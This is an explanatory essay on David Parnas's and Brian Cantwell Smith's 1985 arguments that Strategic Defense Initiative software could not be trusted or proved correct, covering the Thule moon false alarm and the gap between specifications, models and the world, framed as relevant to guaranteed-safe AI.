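# The Strategic Defense Initiative software critiques and the limits of correctness for AI world models

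## What was the Strategic Defense Initiative, and what was its software meant to do?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars", was a United States research programme into defences against nuclear ballistic missiles, launched by President Ronald Reagan in 1983. Its planners wanted satellites, radars and interceptors to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight, with computers running nearly all of the battle. In 1985 two computer scientists, David Parnas in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* and Brian Cantwell Smith in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued from different directions that no proof or trial available before a war could show that such software would work. Their reasoning bears on any machine that people must rely on before they have seen it work. It therefore also bears on guaranteed-safe AI, a family of recent proposals that would use a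 mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings to give a quantitative guarantee of the system's safety.

### From a speech to a programme

According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), Washington and Moscow had avoided talk of missile defences since signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Each side relied on the threat of retaliation. Reagan proposed an alternative in a televised address on 23 March 1983. In the passage on missile defence, which circulates as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he called on the scientists who had built nuclear weapons to find a way of making them "impotent and obsolete". He also ordered a long-term research programme with the ultimate goal of eliminating the threat from strategic nuclear missiles, and conceded that the work might not be finished by the end of the century.

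The Pentagon then gathered more than 50 scientists and engineers under James C. Fletcher to assess whether this was feasible. The fifth volume of the Fletcher study, from a panel under Brockway McMillan, covered battle management, meaning the computing and communications that would connect the sensors and weapons. Fletcher's team was optimistic overall, calling the technical challenges "great but not insurmountable" in the unclassified summary, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). It was more cautious about software, which it expected to be harder to develop than the hardware.

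The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), a new body inside the office of the Secretary of Defense, ran the programme. Its immediate job was research, so that a future President and Congress could decide in the early 1990s whether to start full-scale development. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that Congress commissioned from its own technical advisers, gives this timetable. The programme never produced a working shield, although an editor's note to another edition of the speech, Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), puts the spending at more than $60 billion by the end of the century.

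### One missile in flight

The example below is a single intercontinental missile launched from a silo in the Soviet Union. The timings come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of a panel that advised the SDIO on computing. Most of the software's tasks come from the Office of Technology Assessment, which outlined them for a fairly advanced version of the system.

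The boost phase lasts only several minutes, but it is the best time to hit a missile because the exhaust is bright and the missile is large and fragile. Infrared telescopes on satellites detect the plume. The software has to distinguish the moving missile from the background and clouds, identify its type and launch site, find which armed satellites are within range, choose one, load a flight plan into an interceptor and fire. Then it has to judge whether the shot worked. A hit at this stage is very valuable because a future missile might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. But most of the orbiting weapons would be out of range. A weapon with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5 percent of the earth's surface, so if every launch came from one spot, only about 2.5 percent of the force could reach the missiles.

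When the engines stop, the missile releases a "bus", a small manoeuvring vehicle carrying about ten warheads. The bus sends each warhead onto a slightly different path, and a bus built to beat a defence would also release decoys. The software might tell heavy warheads from light decoys partly by measuring how the bus recoils at each release. Any interceptor meant for the bus would already have to be in flight, perhaps launched before the bus separated from the missile.

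In the next phase, midcourse, warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. They travel together because there is no air to slow the lighter decoys more than the warheads. A full attack might include hundreds of thousands of decoys, which could look much like warheads to every kind of sensor. The software has to keep a track file for each object, which is a history of its motion, and use it to predict where the object will be. It must predict well ahead because an interceptor travelling at 8 km a second needs 250 seconds to reach an impact point 2,000 km away, and the warhead travels 1,750 km in that time. The satellites are moving too, so the software must hand tracks from one satellite to the next and recognise when two satellites have detected the same object.

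The terminal phase may last as little as 40 seconds. Air resistance separates the light decoys from the warheads. Sensors on aircraft and radars on the ground detect the remaining objects, and the software matches these detections with the tracks from sensors in space, decides which warheads to attack first and launches rockets from the ground. A missile launched from a submarine might have almost no midcourse phase, which would remove most of the time for telling warheads from decoys.

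Fletcher's team considered attacks with more than 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, and its answer was to stack defences in layers. The Department of Defense calculated that three layers that each let through 10 percent of warheads would together let through 0.1 percent. Out of 30,000 warheads, that is 30. The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently, and there was reason to doubt that they would. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that poor performance by the early layers would send extra warheads to the later ones and might overload them. The later layers would also depend on track files from the earlier ones.

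People had very little room in this schedule. The agency counted four points at which designers were thinking of letting a person step in:

- Someone could put the system on alert, a decision that might take minutes or hours.
- Someone could authorise the release of weapons, though not one at a time, since hundreds or thousands of interceptors might have to leave within minutes.
- An operator who saw interceptors flying off in obviously wrong directions might order the computers to switch to a back-up method.
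- A commander who had watched the earlier phases might pick from a set of ready-made tactics for the terminal phase.

Each of these needed more software and more communications links, which could make the system less reliable. In one of the agency's illustrations, the computers have a standing rule to fire when a fourth missile appears after three have gone up within a minute. The agency judged overall that the system would run almost completely automatically once on alert.

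### How big, and how good?

The usual figure for the size of this software is ten million lines of code. The Department of Defense summary gives "order of 10 million", and Smith, citing the Fletcher volume on battle management, gives "at least" ten million. John McCarthy (1985), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, cited a page in the same volume for a range of 6 to 10 million instructions. If McCarthy read it correctly, Smith's minimum was the Fletcher panel's maximum, though an instruction is not necessarily a line of code. McCarthy did not think the size was a great obstacle. He wrote that AT&T's telephone switching software ran to 50 million lines and had worked well from the moment it went into operation.

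The exact count matters little. Bowyer notes in *“Star Wars” Revisited* (2002), a teaching guide to the controversy, that Parnas explicitly said his argument did not depend on the size of the software. The purpose of the defence is more important because it determines how reliable the software had to be, and the government was not consistent about that purpose.

Reagan's words suggest a shield, and Parnas read them that way. He reasoned that a country trying to make nuclear weapons obsolete would need extremely high confidence that the software would work when needed. But the SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment that it had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet force, and that in its view Reagan had not either. It planned to deploy the defense in phases. The first would only make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out. Only the third,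 some time after 2005 by the agency's optimistic estimate, was supposed to eliminate the threat.

It would be a disaster if 30 of 30,000 warheads got through a shield over cities, but a defence meant only to create doubt in an attacker's mind can miss most of them. The agency estimated that a first-phase system might stop between a few warheads and a modest fraction of them. Even so, if the system used its ground-based interceptors to defend selected targets such as missile silos, starting with those that had the fewest warheads heading for them, a useful share of the silos might survive. An attacker who could not predict which ones would survive would have a reason to hesitate.

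Even with this modest goal, software failure could do harm. The agency defined a catastrophic failure as a drop in performance of 90 percent or more, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. A defence that failed this badly would protect neither cities nor missile silos. It might still deter an attacker who did not know about the flaw, but a government that had given up part of its retaliatory force because it trusted the defence would be badly exposed.

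The dispute was about whether the software could be *trustworthy*, meaning that there are good grounds for confidence that the chance of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low, even if small errors remain. Nobody needed it to be free of errors, and the Eastport Study Group assumed that any program of this size would contain some.

### Programs, proofs and tests

There are several ways to look for such grounds, and Smith's example about delivering milk can be extended to illustrate them all.

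A *program* is a set of step-by-step instructions. A program for delivering milk might begin "drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery on the corner, drop off the milk." A *specification* states what the program has to achieve without saying how. Here it might be "make one delivery at each store and drive the shortest possible total distance." *Program verification* is a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. In this example, the proof would show that a van following the instructions makes one delivery at each store and that no shorter route would do so.

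Both the route and the proof rely on a street map, so "shorter" means shorter on that map. The map is a *model*, a simplified description of part of the world, and it includes streets, stores and distances but no roadworks.

*Testing* means running the program and watching what happens. The dairy could run a partial trial by sending the van to three stores on a quiet Sunday. A *test in real use* would be the whole round on an ordinary working morning, with the usual traffic and a full load of milk. In a *simulation*, the program runs against a model instead of the real world, so a computer would move an imaginary van around the map. The dairy could try thousands of mornings this way, quickly and easily. But if a bridge closed last week and the map still shows it as open, the proof and the simulation would both succeed even though the real van couldn't cross the river.

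For missile defence, a partial trial might have meant firing a few interceptors at a few missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Even that would have required the United States to abandon the 1972 treaty or get it changed, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A simulation would feed the software imaginary attacks, while testing it in real use would have taken a nuclear war. Smith wrote that proof was still limited in 1985 to programs of up to several hundred lines.

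### June 1985

The SDIO had by then convened a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, later known as the Eastport Study Group, to identify the computing problems and recommend research on them. Parnas was a member. He had more than 20 years of software engineering research behind him, including more than eight years of work on software for military aircraft, and he had not objected to defence projects before. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter on why the software would not be trustworthy. The panel continued without him and reported in December that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed over the next several years, provided that the SDIO chose the right overall design.

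Smith wrote his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at a congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. Smith worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford. He also belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which sponsored a debate at MIT the same year. Bowyer recounts that Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum debated two members who had stayed on the panel, Charles Seitz and the chairman, Danny Cohen.

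Parnas argued that nobody would have good reason to trust the system, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the one battle in which it had to work. Smith argued that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification, not that the partial model on which both are based matches the world.

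## Why did David Parnas hold that the software could not be trusted?

In the first of his eight essays, Parnas tried to explain why software lagged so far behind older kinds of engineering. Buyers of other engineered products can usually expect the design of a finished, tested product to be right, while software buyers can expect bugs and often get a disclaimer instead of a warranty. Parnas attributed this to the nature of programs rather than to bad programmers, and thought the best programmers in the world would have the same trouble.

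### Smooth quantities and sudden jumps

Engineers in traditional fields mostly work with quantities that vary smoothly. Continuous functions describe these quantities, and Parnas took this to mean that a small change in input always produces a correspondingly small change in output. Scott Rosenberg's blog Wordyard illustrates the idea with a radio's volume knob. If 2 is soft and 10 is loud, a listener knows roughly what to expect in between.

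Besides continuity, the engineer needs a limit on steepness, because a continuous function can still be very steep. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and the engineer has tested the product at points one unit apart. A few tests then cover the infinitely many points between them, because each of those points is within half a unit of a tested one and its output differs from the result there by at most L/2.

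No such limit holds for programs in general. A missile-defence program might store the number of objects it is tracking as a 16-bit signed integer, a common format whose largest value is 32,767. Tests with 10, 1,000 and 30,000 objects would all succeed. With 32,768 objects, the count would wrap round to −32,768, and the routine that allocates computing time would be working with a negative number of objects. The earlier tests would give no sign of this fault. The attacks that Fletcher's team considered included 30,000 warheads, not counting decoys.

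Programs usually have too many possible states for engineers to test them all. Engineers could test every state of the switching systems they built before computers, because those systems had few. But a program with just 100 independent yes-or-no variables has 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has no comparable repetition, because programmers seldom have a reason to write the same thing repeatedly.

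Software engineers can divide a program into modules small enough to analyse completely, though Parnas warned that interactions between the modules still surprise people. They can also replace continuous mathematics with mathematical logic, which handles sudden jumps. In 1985, however, the resulting formulas were often harder to understand than the program they described.

Parnas wrote that improved technology would not remove this difference between software and other engineering. He was surely right that programs will continue to have discrete states. How much harm that does depends on how well people and machines can handle the logic, and he could report only very slow progress on that. Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, records an objection from Yale Lubkin, an executive at an electronic-warfare company. Lubkin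 pointed out that brains are also discrete systems, and that even an inchworm can feel for the edges of safe ground and learn a path that avoids them. His example depends on repeated trials, however, since the inchworm learns by probing the edge many times.

### What a missile battle would add

The argument so far applies as much to payroll software as to missile defence. Parnas's next essay lists six characteristics of battle-management software and draws a consequence from each.

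The program would have to track and hit targets whose flight characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and distinguish them from decoys that were just as unknown. Programmers need this information to choose the rules for recognising a target, the rate at which sensors take readings and the filters that remove noise. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if they guessed and the enemy could change those characteristics on the day of the battle. Bowyer describes a later dispute over the same problem, in which a whistle-blower, Nira Schwartz, alleged that the contractor TRW had greatly overstated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A team that reviewed the allegations found that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

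Nobody could predict which equipment would survive, either. An attacker would try to jam the communication channels and destroy some of the satellites. Designers did know how to make software "fail soft", so that it loses performance gradually as parts break, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions:

- Past experience shows which failures are likely.
- Failures are rare and independent of one another.
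- The system has capacity to spare.
- A missed deadline does no lasting harm.

He thought that missile defence met none of them.

Spare computers are the usual protection against breakdowns. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 1985, which Adams summarises, Parnas argued that such redundancy is expensive in space and protects against worn-out components, not design mistakes. If two computers break down independently, each with a chance of 1 in 100, both will be down 1 time in 10,000. But if they run the same flawed program and the attack triggers the flaw, both will fail. The Eastport Study Group suggested research on having several teams write the same program separately, with the system choosing among their answers. It also wanted someone to check whether the teams would tend to make the same mistakes. The teams would share a specification, so a wrong guess in it about Soviet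 decoys would go into every version.

Two more of the characteristics rule out the usual ways of making software reliable. No one could test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and no one would have time to repair it during one. Repairs in the field were common in 1985. Parnas wrote of programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. When Danny Cohen offered the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch up to the last second, but a president could not call Moscow and ask for a delay.

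The software also had to meet deadlines. Software of this kind repeats its main calculations at fixed intervals, and programmers make sure it keeps up by working out the heaviest possible load in advance and building a schedule for it. If a processor needs one millisecond to update each track and must update all of them every second, it can handle at most 1,000 tracks. In a real attack, the number of tracks would depend on the enemy, as would the number of processors still working, so Parnas concluded that nobody could state the worst case with any confidence. As an example of the effect of an unexpected load, Adams cites the military's worldwide command network, which passed messages satisfactorily in routine operation but performed much worse when operators connected more regional centres during an exercise.

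Finally, the system would keep changing. Most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, different groups would modify them independently, and new types would arrive even after deployment. Every change to the way two parts communicate makes the next change harder to get right. When Adams asked software analysts and engineers to name the toughest problem facing SDI software, most answered "changing requirements".

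Other systems share some of these difficulties. Bowyer compares missile defence with chess programs, telephone switching, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets on six properties that make software hard to design and test, such as an intelligent adversary who wants to fool it. Only missile defence has all six, though fighter jets, the systems Parnas knew best, come closest.

### Would better methods have helped?

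Parnas once heard a teacher sum up the usual way of writing programs as "Think like a computer." The programmer writes down what the machine should do first, then what it should do next, and so on to the end. This works for short programs. Once there are branches and loops, the machine can reach the same step by many routes, and the programmer has to remember all of them and what each stored value means along the way. When several computers run at once, there is no single sequence to follow. Parnas thought large programs worked anyway because programming was a craft of trial and error. Companies spent at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and released it once new errors were turning up slowly enough to satisfy management.

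Parnas was one of the main academics proposing better methods. He was best known for "information hiding", the principle that each module should hide a design decision so that people working on other modules need not know it. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to show that such methods worked on real military software by building a second version of an existing program. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, a *Peace Magazine* interview, Parnas (1987) described the job as rewriting the navigation and weapon-delivery software for a fighter jet. This work, the Software Cost Reduction project, is the closest thing to an experiment in his case against SDI.

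The Navy expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going after eight. The team had shown that it could write down complete requirements before starting the design, divide the program into modules, specify each module precisely and document the result formally. It had not yet shown that these methods produced reliable code that was small and fast enough. The methods reduced errors and the need for testing but did not eliminate either.

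The team had difficulty where it lacked experience. For example, it wanted to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape inside one module, so that programmers could change the model without changing the rest of the software. This proved unexpectedly hard because nobody had designed such a module before. Parnas concluded that good methods work well for people who have already built something similar, and nobody had built anything like SDI's battle-management software.

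Parnas drew this lesson from a single unfinished project that he had run himself. A critic could say that it only shows how slow one team was, but the team worked under unusually favorable conditions. The Navy already had a working program for the same job, so the team could find out what the software was supposed to do. The SDI programmers would have had no existing program to consult.

Parnas also doubted that automatic programming would make the software trustworthy. People would write only a specification, and the computer would find a program to meet it. He had heard this promise throughout his career. In the 1940s, automatic programming meant a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code, and later it meant languages such as FORTRAN. Writing a specification that sets out the steps of the calculation is already programming. If the specification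 states only the desired result, Parnas expected the computer to produce a program far too slow for a missile battle. People also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they did not have the information to write one they could trust.

Parnas's essay on artificial intelligence distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is the use of computers for problems that once needed human intelligence. Parnas had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program relied on careful study of its own problem, and he found no general technique he could borrow. The second is rule-based programming, which he called dangerous. Researchers interviewed human experts, wrote down their rules of thumb and added a rule whenever they met a case the existing ones did not cover. The rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and nobody could tell when the program would fail. The success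 everyone cited was a program that configured VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain.

These complaints are about handwritten rules, so they do not automatically apply to systems that learn from data. Parnas also made the simpler objection that rule-based programs copy experts, and he doubted that anyone could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads. A program that learned from examples would have had much the same problem, because it would have needed examples of the decoys the Soviet Union was going to use.

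### How good is good enough?

Parnas thought that the military software people depended on every day was probably not correct, and they depended on it all the same.

*Correct* and *trustworthy* are different properties. Adams reports that the Office of Technology Assessment called software correct if it satisfies its specification, and defined trustworthiness as the probability that it contains no errors that would make the system fail catastrophically. A program that misspells a word on an operator's screen is incorrect but might still be trustworthy. The system could also fail in battle even if its software followed the specification exactly, because the specification left out a type of decoy.

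Parnas wanted more than a high probability that the software would work. Frederick Brooks, a prominent software engineer who believed that existing technology was enough to build the SDI software, had asked how good was good enough. Parnas answered in a letter to the magazine *IEEE Computer* that people would have to know, with high confidence, how good the system was, and know that it would not fail catastrophically. By this standard, a program with no fatal flaws could still fall short, because nobody could know that it had none. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that an untrustworthy system would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence. A government that cannot tell whether its defence works has to keep its missiles, even if the defence is excellent.

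For the same reason, counting errors does not show whether the software can be trusted. Adams reproduces a projection for a command-and-control program of one million lines, a tenth of the usual estimate for SDI. The program would take about seven and a half years to reach "99.9 percent reliability", and its errors would by then total more than 6,000. That total does not show whether any of the errors is the kind that would lose the battle. Nor can we assume that the software improves steadily as errors are removed. Adams cites estimates that a programmer who removes one error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another.

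Percentages can mislead in the other direction. A defence that stops 99.9 percent of warheads on average might let a few through in every attack, or it might stop every warhead in 999 attacks and none in the thousandth because of a single flaw in shared software.

### Which claims could better technology overturn?

Parnas also wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. Wordyard judged in 2007 that he had been right. Nobody built the full system, but that alone does not prove that it was impossible to build.

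Some of Parnas's claims depended on the tools of 1985. Better tools might make large logical formulas manageable, turn specifications into fast programs or produce AI that does not rely on hand-written rules. Commander James Offutt, the SDI official to whom Parnas addressed his resignation, said it was "probably true" that current techniques would not be reliable, according to the *New York Times* report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). The SDIO had asked Parnas and his colleagues to look for new ones. The Eastport Study Group, the panel that carried on without Parnas, also accepted that software technology faced rather inflexible limits. It hoped to work within them by choosing a simpler design, with much less coordination between satellites. It found that tight coordination, such as making sure that two satellites do not shoot at the same target,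 improved performance by only about 20 percent. Giving that up would remove a lot of complexity for little loss in performance, which is a good answer to Parnas's worries about size and interacting parts.

Faster computers and better programming languages do not reveal what weapons and decoys the Soviet Union will launch, which satellites will survive, or how many objects will be in the sky at once. Parnas's case was strongest here, and Bowyer thinks its essence is the premise that if the specification is inherently unknown, nobody can know whether they have written the right program. The Eastport panel agreed that the requirements did not exist yet and proposed to discover them by building and revising prototypes. Designers can reasonably find out what they want this way, but they cannot learn from a prototype what an enemy has decided to do.

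Under any technology, the nature of nuclear war would rule out a realistic test of the software and leave no time for repairs.

The argument is less absolute than it looks, because ignorance of the environment comes in degrees. Bowyer noticed that people who accept the argument for the 1980s often still think a defence against a handful of simple missiles might be feasible. He suggests that they are imagining a system with far more capacity than the threat requires, much as a bridge builder allows a margin of safety. This is an observation about what people find plausible, and he offers no such system as proof. Still, it fits the reasoning, since a designer who can put firm limits on what might happen does not need to know exactly what will happen.

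### Competence, haste and money

McCarthy complained in a July 1985 letter that the scientists who called the software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The charge does not fit Parnas very well. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, and he was cleared for military secrets. Mohr adds that Parnas had helped develop the battle software for the A-7 fighter-bomber.

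Others told the *Los Angeles Times* that Parnas had been too hasty, and they had a point. He made up his mind after the panel's first meeting, and the panel went on to meet for 17 days, so he resigned without having considered the decentralised design it eventually recommended. Charles Seitz, who had stayed on, presented the panel's case to him in the MIT debate later that year, arguing that the right architecture would solve the problems. According to Bowyer's summary, Parnas held that it made no difference what anyone built or how, because nobody would be able to test whether it met the requirements.

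In the last essay, Parnas wrote that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and that all its members stood to profit if the programme continued. The SDIO paid them $1,000 a day. Parnas wrote in his resignation letter that many people saw SDI as a "pot of gold" for research projects. In the 1987 interview, he recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real but told him the programme was good for their laboratories.

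The panel's membership gives the charge some support. Apart from two Navy research officers, the main members came from universities and private companies, and they recommended that the SDIO pay for several prototypes and a long list of basic research. None of this shows that money changed anyone's judgement. The replies that newspapers printed were about feasibility. Seitz told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way, and that the problems were interesting and difficult. The panel thanked Parnas by name in its report. Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out. He kept them, and by 1987 he no longer wanted new ones from the American military.

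## What does a proof of correctness leave unproved?

Smith began his Budapest paper with the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon and its computers reported a Soviet missile attack. He thought this could have happened even if somebody had proved the software correct, and his reasons apply to any program that acts on the world outside the computer.

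### The moon over Thule

The station at Thule was the first in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the US Air Force called for within weeks of the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. It had four fixed antennas, each bigger than a football field and each sending out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile climbing from Siberia would pass through the beams. Computers would estimate its path and predict where it would land, giving the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs at least 15 minutes' warning.

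Smith took the story from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, which relied on newspaper and wire reports from December 1960. In his version, common sense prevailed at a hastily convened conference because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent while bombers waited on the runways. Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof*, quoted in the blog post *SAGE* (2011), describes the scene inside NORAD. The president of IBM and two other business leaders were visiting the war room when the alarm indicator began to climb. Senior officers ran in when it reached level four, and staff hustled the visitors out at level five, which meant 99.9 percent certainty of an attack.

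The official histories describe a calmer response. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study, the alarm did reach level five, the highest, but NORAD's staff treated it as false because the computers predicted no impacts. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also mentions the missing impact points, and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false too. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) agrees that people quickly understood the mistake, but it cites the Pentagon study, so it is not independent evidence. The military had an obvious interest in sounding calm, but in MacKenzie's account, too, no ellipses marking targets formed on the map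 of North America, and the "minutes to go" indicator showed nothing.

Smith had the main facts right but probably overstated the importance of Khrushchev's travels. The officers also had good reason to doubt a station that had been in service for five days. NORAD's history dates the start of the station's fully automatic operation to 31 January 1961, almost four months later.

Another of Smith's examples, in which an operator mounted a training tape by mistake and set off a false alarm, needs a larger correction. The incident was almost certainly the one in November 1979, and Smith gave the press version, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning display, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault.

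The moon could register as many missiles partly because engineers had designed the radars for objects up to 3,000 miles away. An echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds. A radar calculates distance from the delay, so if it has sent many more pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the late echo with the wrong pulse and get a much shorter distance. MacKenzie adds that the software was built to track fast-rising missiles, so it counted repeated echoes from the slow-rising moon as separate objects.

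Ray records that the Air Force's requirement of November 1957 told the builders to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Somebody had therefore thought about natural causes of false alarms and still left out the moon. This makes carelessness by the designers, which Smith expected readers to blame, a less convincing explanation.

Engineers then kept moon echoes out of the computer, but within ten months the early-warning system had false alarms from two other sources. The first was electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment near the radars. After engineers fixed that, satellites and fragments of satellites set off more false alarms until another modification in July 1961. Smith ended his paper by warning that there would always be another moonrise, meaning another event that the designers had not anticipated.

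### From the program to the world

Smith's argument has four steps. First, a computer works on representations, which are descriptions of facts and rules stored inside it. For example, a system that gives drugs to hospital patients works on numbers that stand for things like a patient's weight and how fast the body absorbs the drug, rather than on the patients directly.

Second, somebody has to choose the terms of these descriptions, and that choice is a model. The designer of the drug system might assume that absorption is proportional to weight or to body surface area, or that it depends on weight, age and sex in a more complicated way.

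Third, every model leaves things out. The drug model omits the patient's taste in music, and a hospital blueprint shows the beams but not the proteins in the wood. Smith thought models had to be partial to work, however good their designers, because a model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself.

The fourth step is that we act on the whole of a thing, including everything the model ignored. The drug, for example, enters the whole patient. Smith used traffic lights to show what can go wrong. Some detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, and cyclists get stuck at red lights because a bicycle contains too little. He had also seen a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because it was slower than any vehicle the designers had allowed for.

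He drew this as a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. The right half of the diagram is the *model-world relation*, or how well the model matches the part of the world it describes. A proof of correctness covers only the left half, the relation between the program and the model, because it compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model.

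The early-warning software fits this diagram. Suppose its specification had been "raise the alarm to level five when many objects rise through the beams", and its model had assumed that every echo came from an object within 3,000 miles. A program could have met this specification perfectly and still raised the alarm on the night of 5 October. The false alarm would not have made the proof of correctness invalid.

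Smith pointed out that model theory, a branch of logic, also deals with the left-hand relation, between a description such as a program and its model. He wrote that there was no theory of the right-hand relation, between the model and the world. He attributed this partly to history, since logicians developed their formal methods mainly for mathematics. The subject matter of mathematics is already abstract structures, so matching a model to it causes little trouble. People also did not agree on what a theory of the match between model and world would look like, or whether it could be formal.

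### Fourteen equals one times fourteen

A proof also doesn't show that the specification captures what people want. A specification can fail to do this even in arithmetic, where it doesn't have to describe the outside world.

Smith imagined a factoring program whose specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes code that tries pairs of numbers until two work, and proves that it meets the specification. A user enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program will always return 1 and C. The proof contains no mistake, since 1 × 14 is 14, but the specification didn't rule out 1, which is useless as an answer.

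The obvious repair is to require that neither A nor B is 1, but the program may then return −1 and −14, which also multiply to 14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 rules out both bad answers, but then primes such as 13 have no acceptable answer. No program can meet the new specification for every input until somebody decides what should happen with primes.

Smith still saw value in proofs, because trying to write one forces people to state their model explicitly and often reveals bugs like this one. But he objected to treating the specification as the standard of truth, since specifications for real systems are long formal texts with bugs of their own. When a proof fails, the error is as likely to be in the specification as in the program, and people usually adjust both until they match.

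Physical products are harder to specify than arithmetic. Smith asked readers to imagine ordering a refrigerator from a supplier, with a contract precise enough that they would be happy with anything that met it. The contract might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic metre, a power limit of 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. A cold plastic bag might meet these requirements, as might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that hurls projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. Buyers don't normally rule out such products explicitly because they rely on the supplier's common sense.

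The same contract is also too strict, because a perfectly good refrigerator would violate it if a customer unplugged it or put a running toaster inside. To rule out such cases, the contract has to describe proper use, which means describing kitchens and customers as well. A contract for missile defence would likewise have had to describe the conditions the system would operate in, including the Soviet Union.

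### The case against the word "correct"

Smith wanted computer scientists to say *relative consistency* instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions of a similar kind are compatible. He called the older word "somewhere between misleading and immoral" because he was worried about what a politician or a general would take it to mean. Someone who hears that a launch system has been proved correct will probably think it launches missiles only when it should.

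The founders of program verification had encouraged high hopes for it. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2007), a bibliography of the dispute, quotes one of them, C. A. R. Hoare. He predicted that once people had proved the correctness of a program, its compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) and its hardware, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the properties of the program's results. This prediction doesn't account for conditions the designers failed to anticipate, such as radar echoes from the moon.

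Smith also asked whose intention a correct program was supposed to fulfil. In his example, the people want peace, which the President takes to mean a strong defence and the Defense Department takes to mean nuclear weapons. The request then passes through weapons designers, computer companies and engineers to a technician, who has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The technician's program can be correct even if someone higher up misunderstood what the people wanted.

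Designers have an incentive to prove things near the bottom of this chain. They can prove that a program raises the voltage on a certain wire by three volts. They would like to prove that it launches a missile only if the attack is real, but that depends on the radars, the operators and what is in the sky.

Smith thought that people face the same limits as machines, since human reasoning also relies on partial models. A person with a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe worried him as much as a computer in the same position. He suggested using arms treaties to slow the weapons down. He noted that armies expect soldiers to be reliable rather than "correct", and to use judgement when their orders don't fit the situation. An army may court-martial a soldier who follows an order to murder civilians.

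### What Parnas added

Parnas reached a similar conclusion in his essay on verification, but he argued from practical difficulties. The proofs he had seen were for short programs that did well-defined mathematical tasks. He had never seen one for a model of the earth's gravity field, an ordinary program in military work. The most practical methods also assumed that a program ran one step at a time, but missile defence would need many processes running at once.

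These are complaints about the state of the art, and Smith made some of them too. Parnas's objection to the specification is more fundamental, because without a specification he could trust, he did not know what a proof about SDI software would mean even if he had one.

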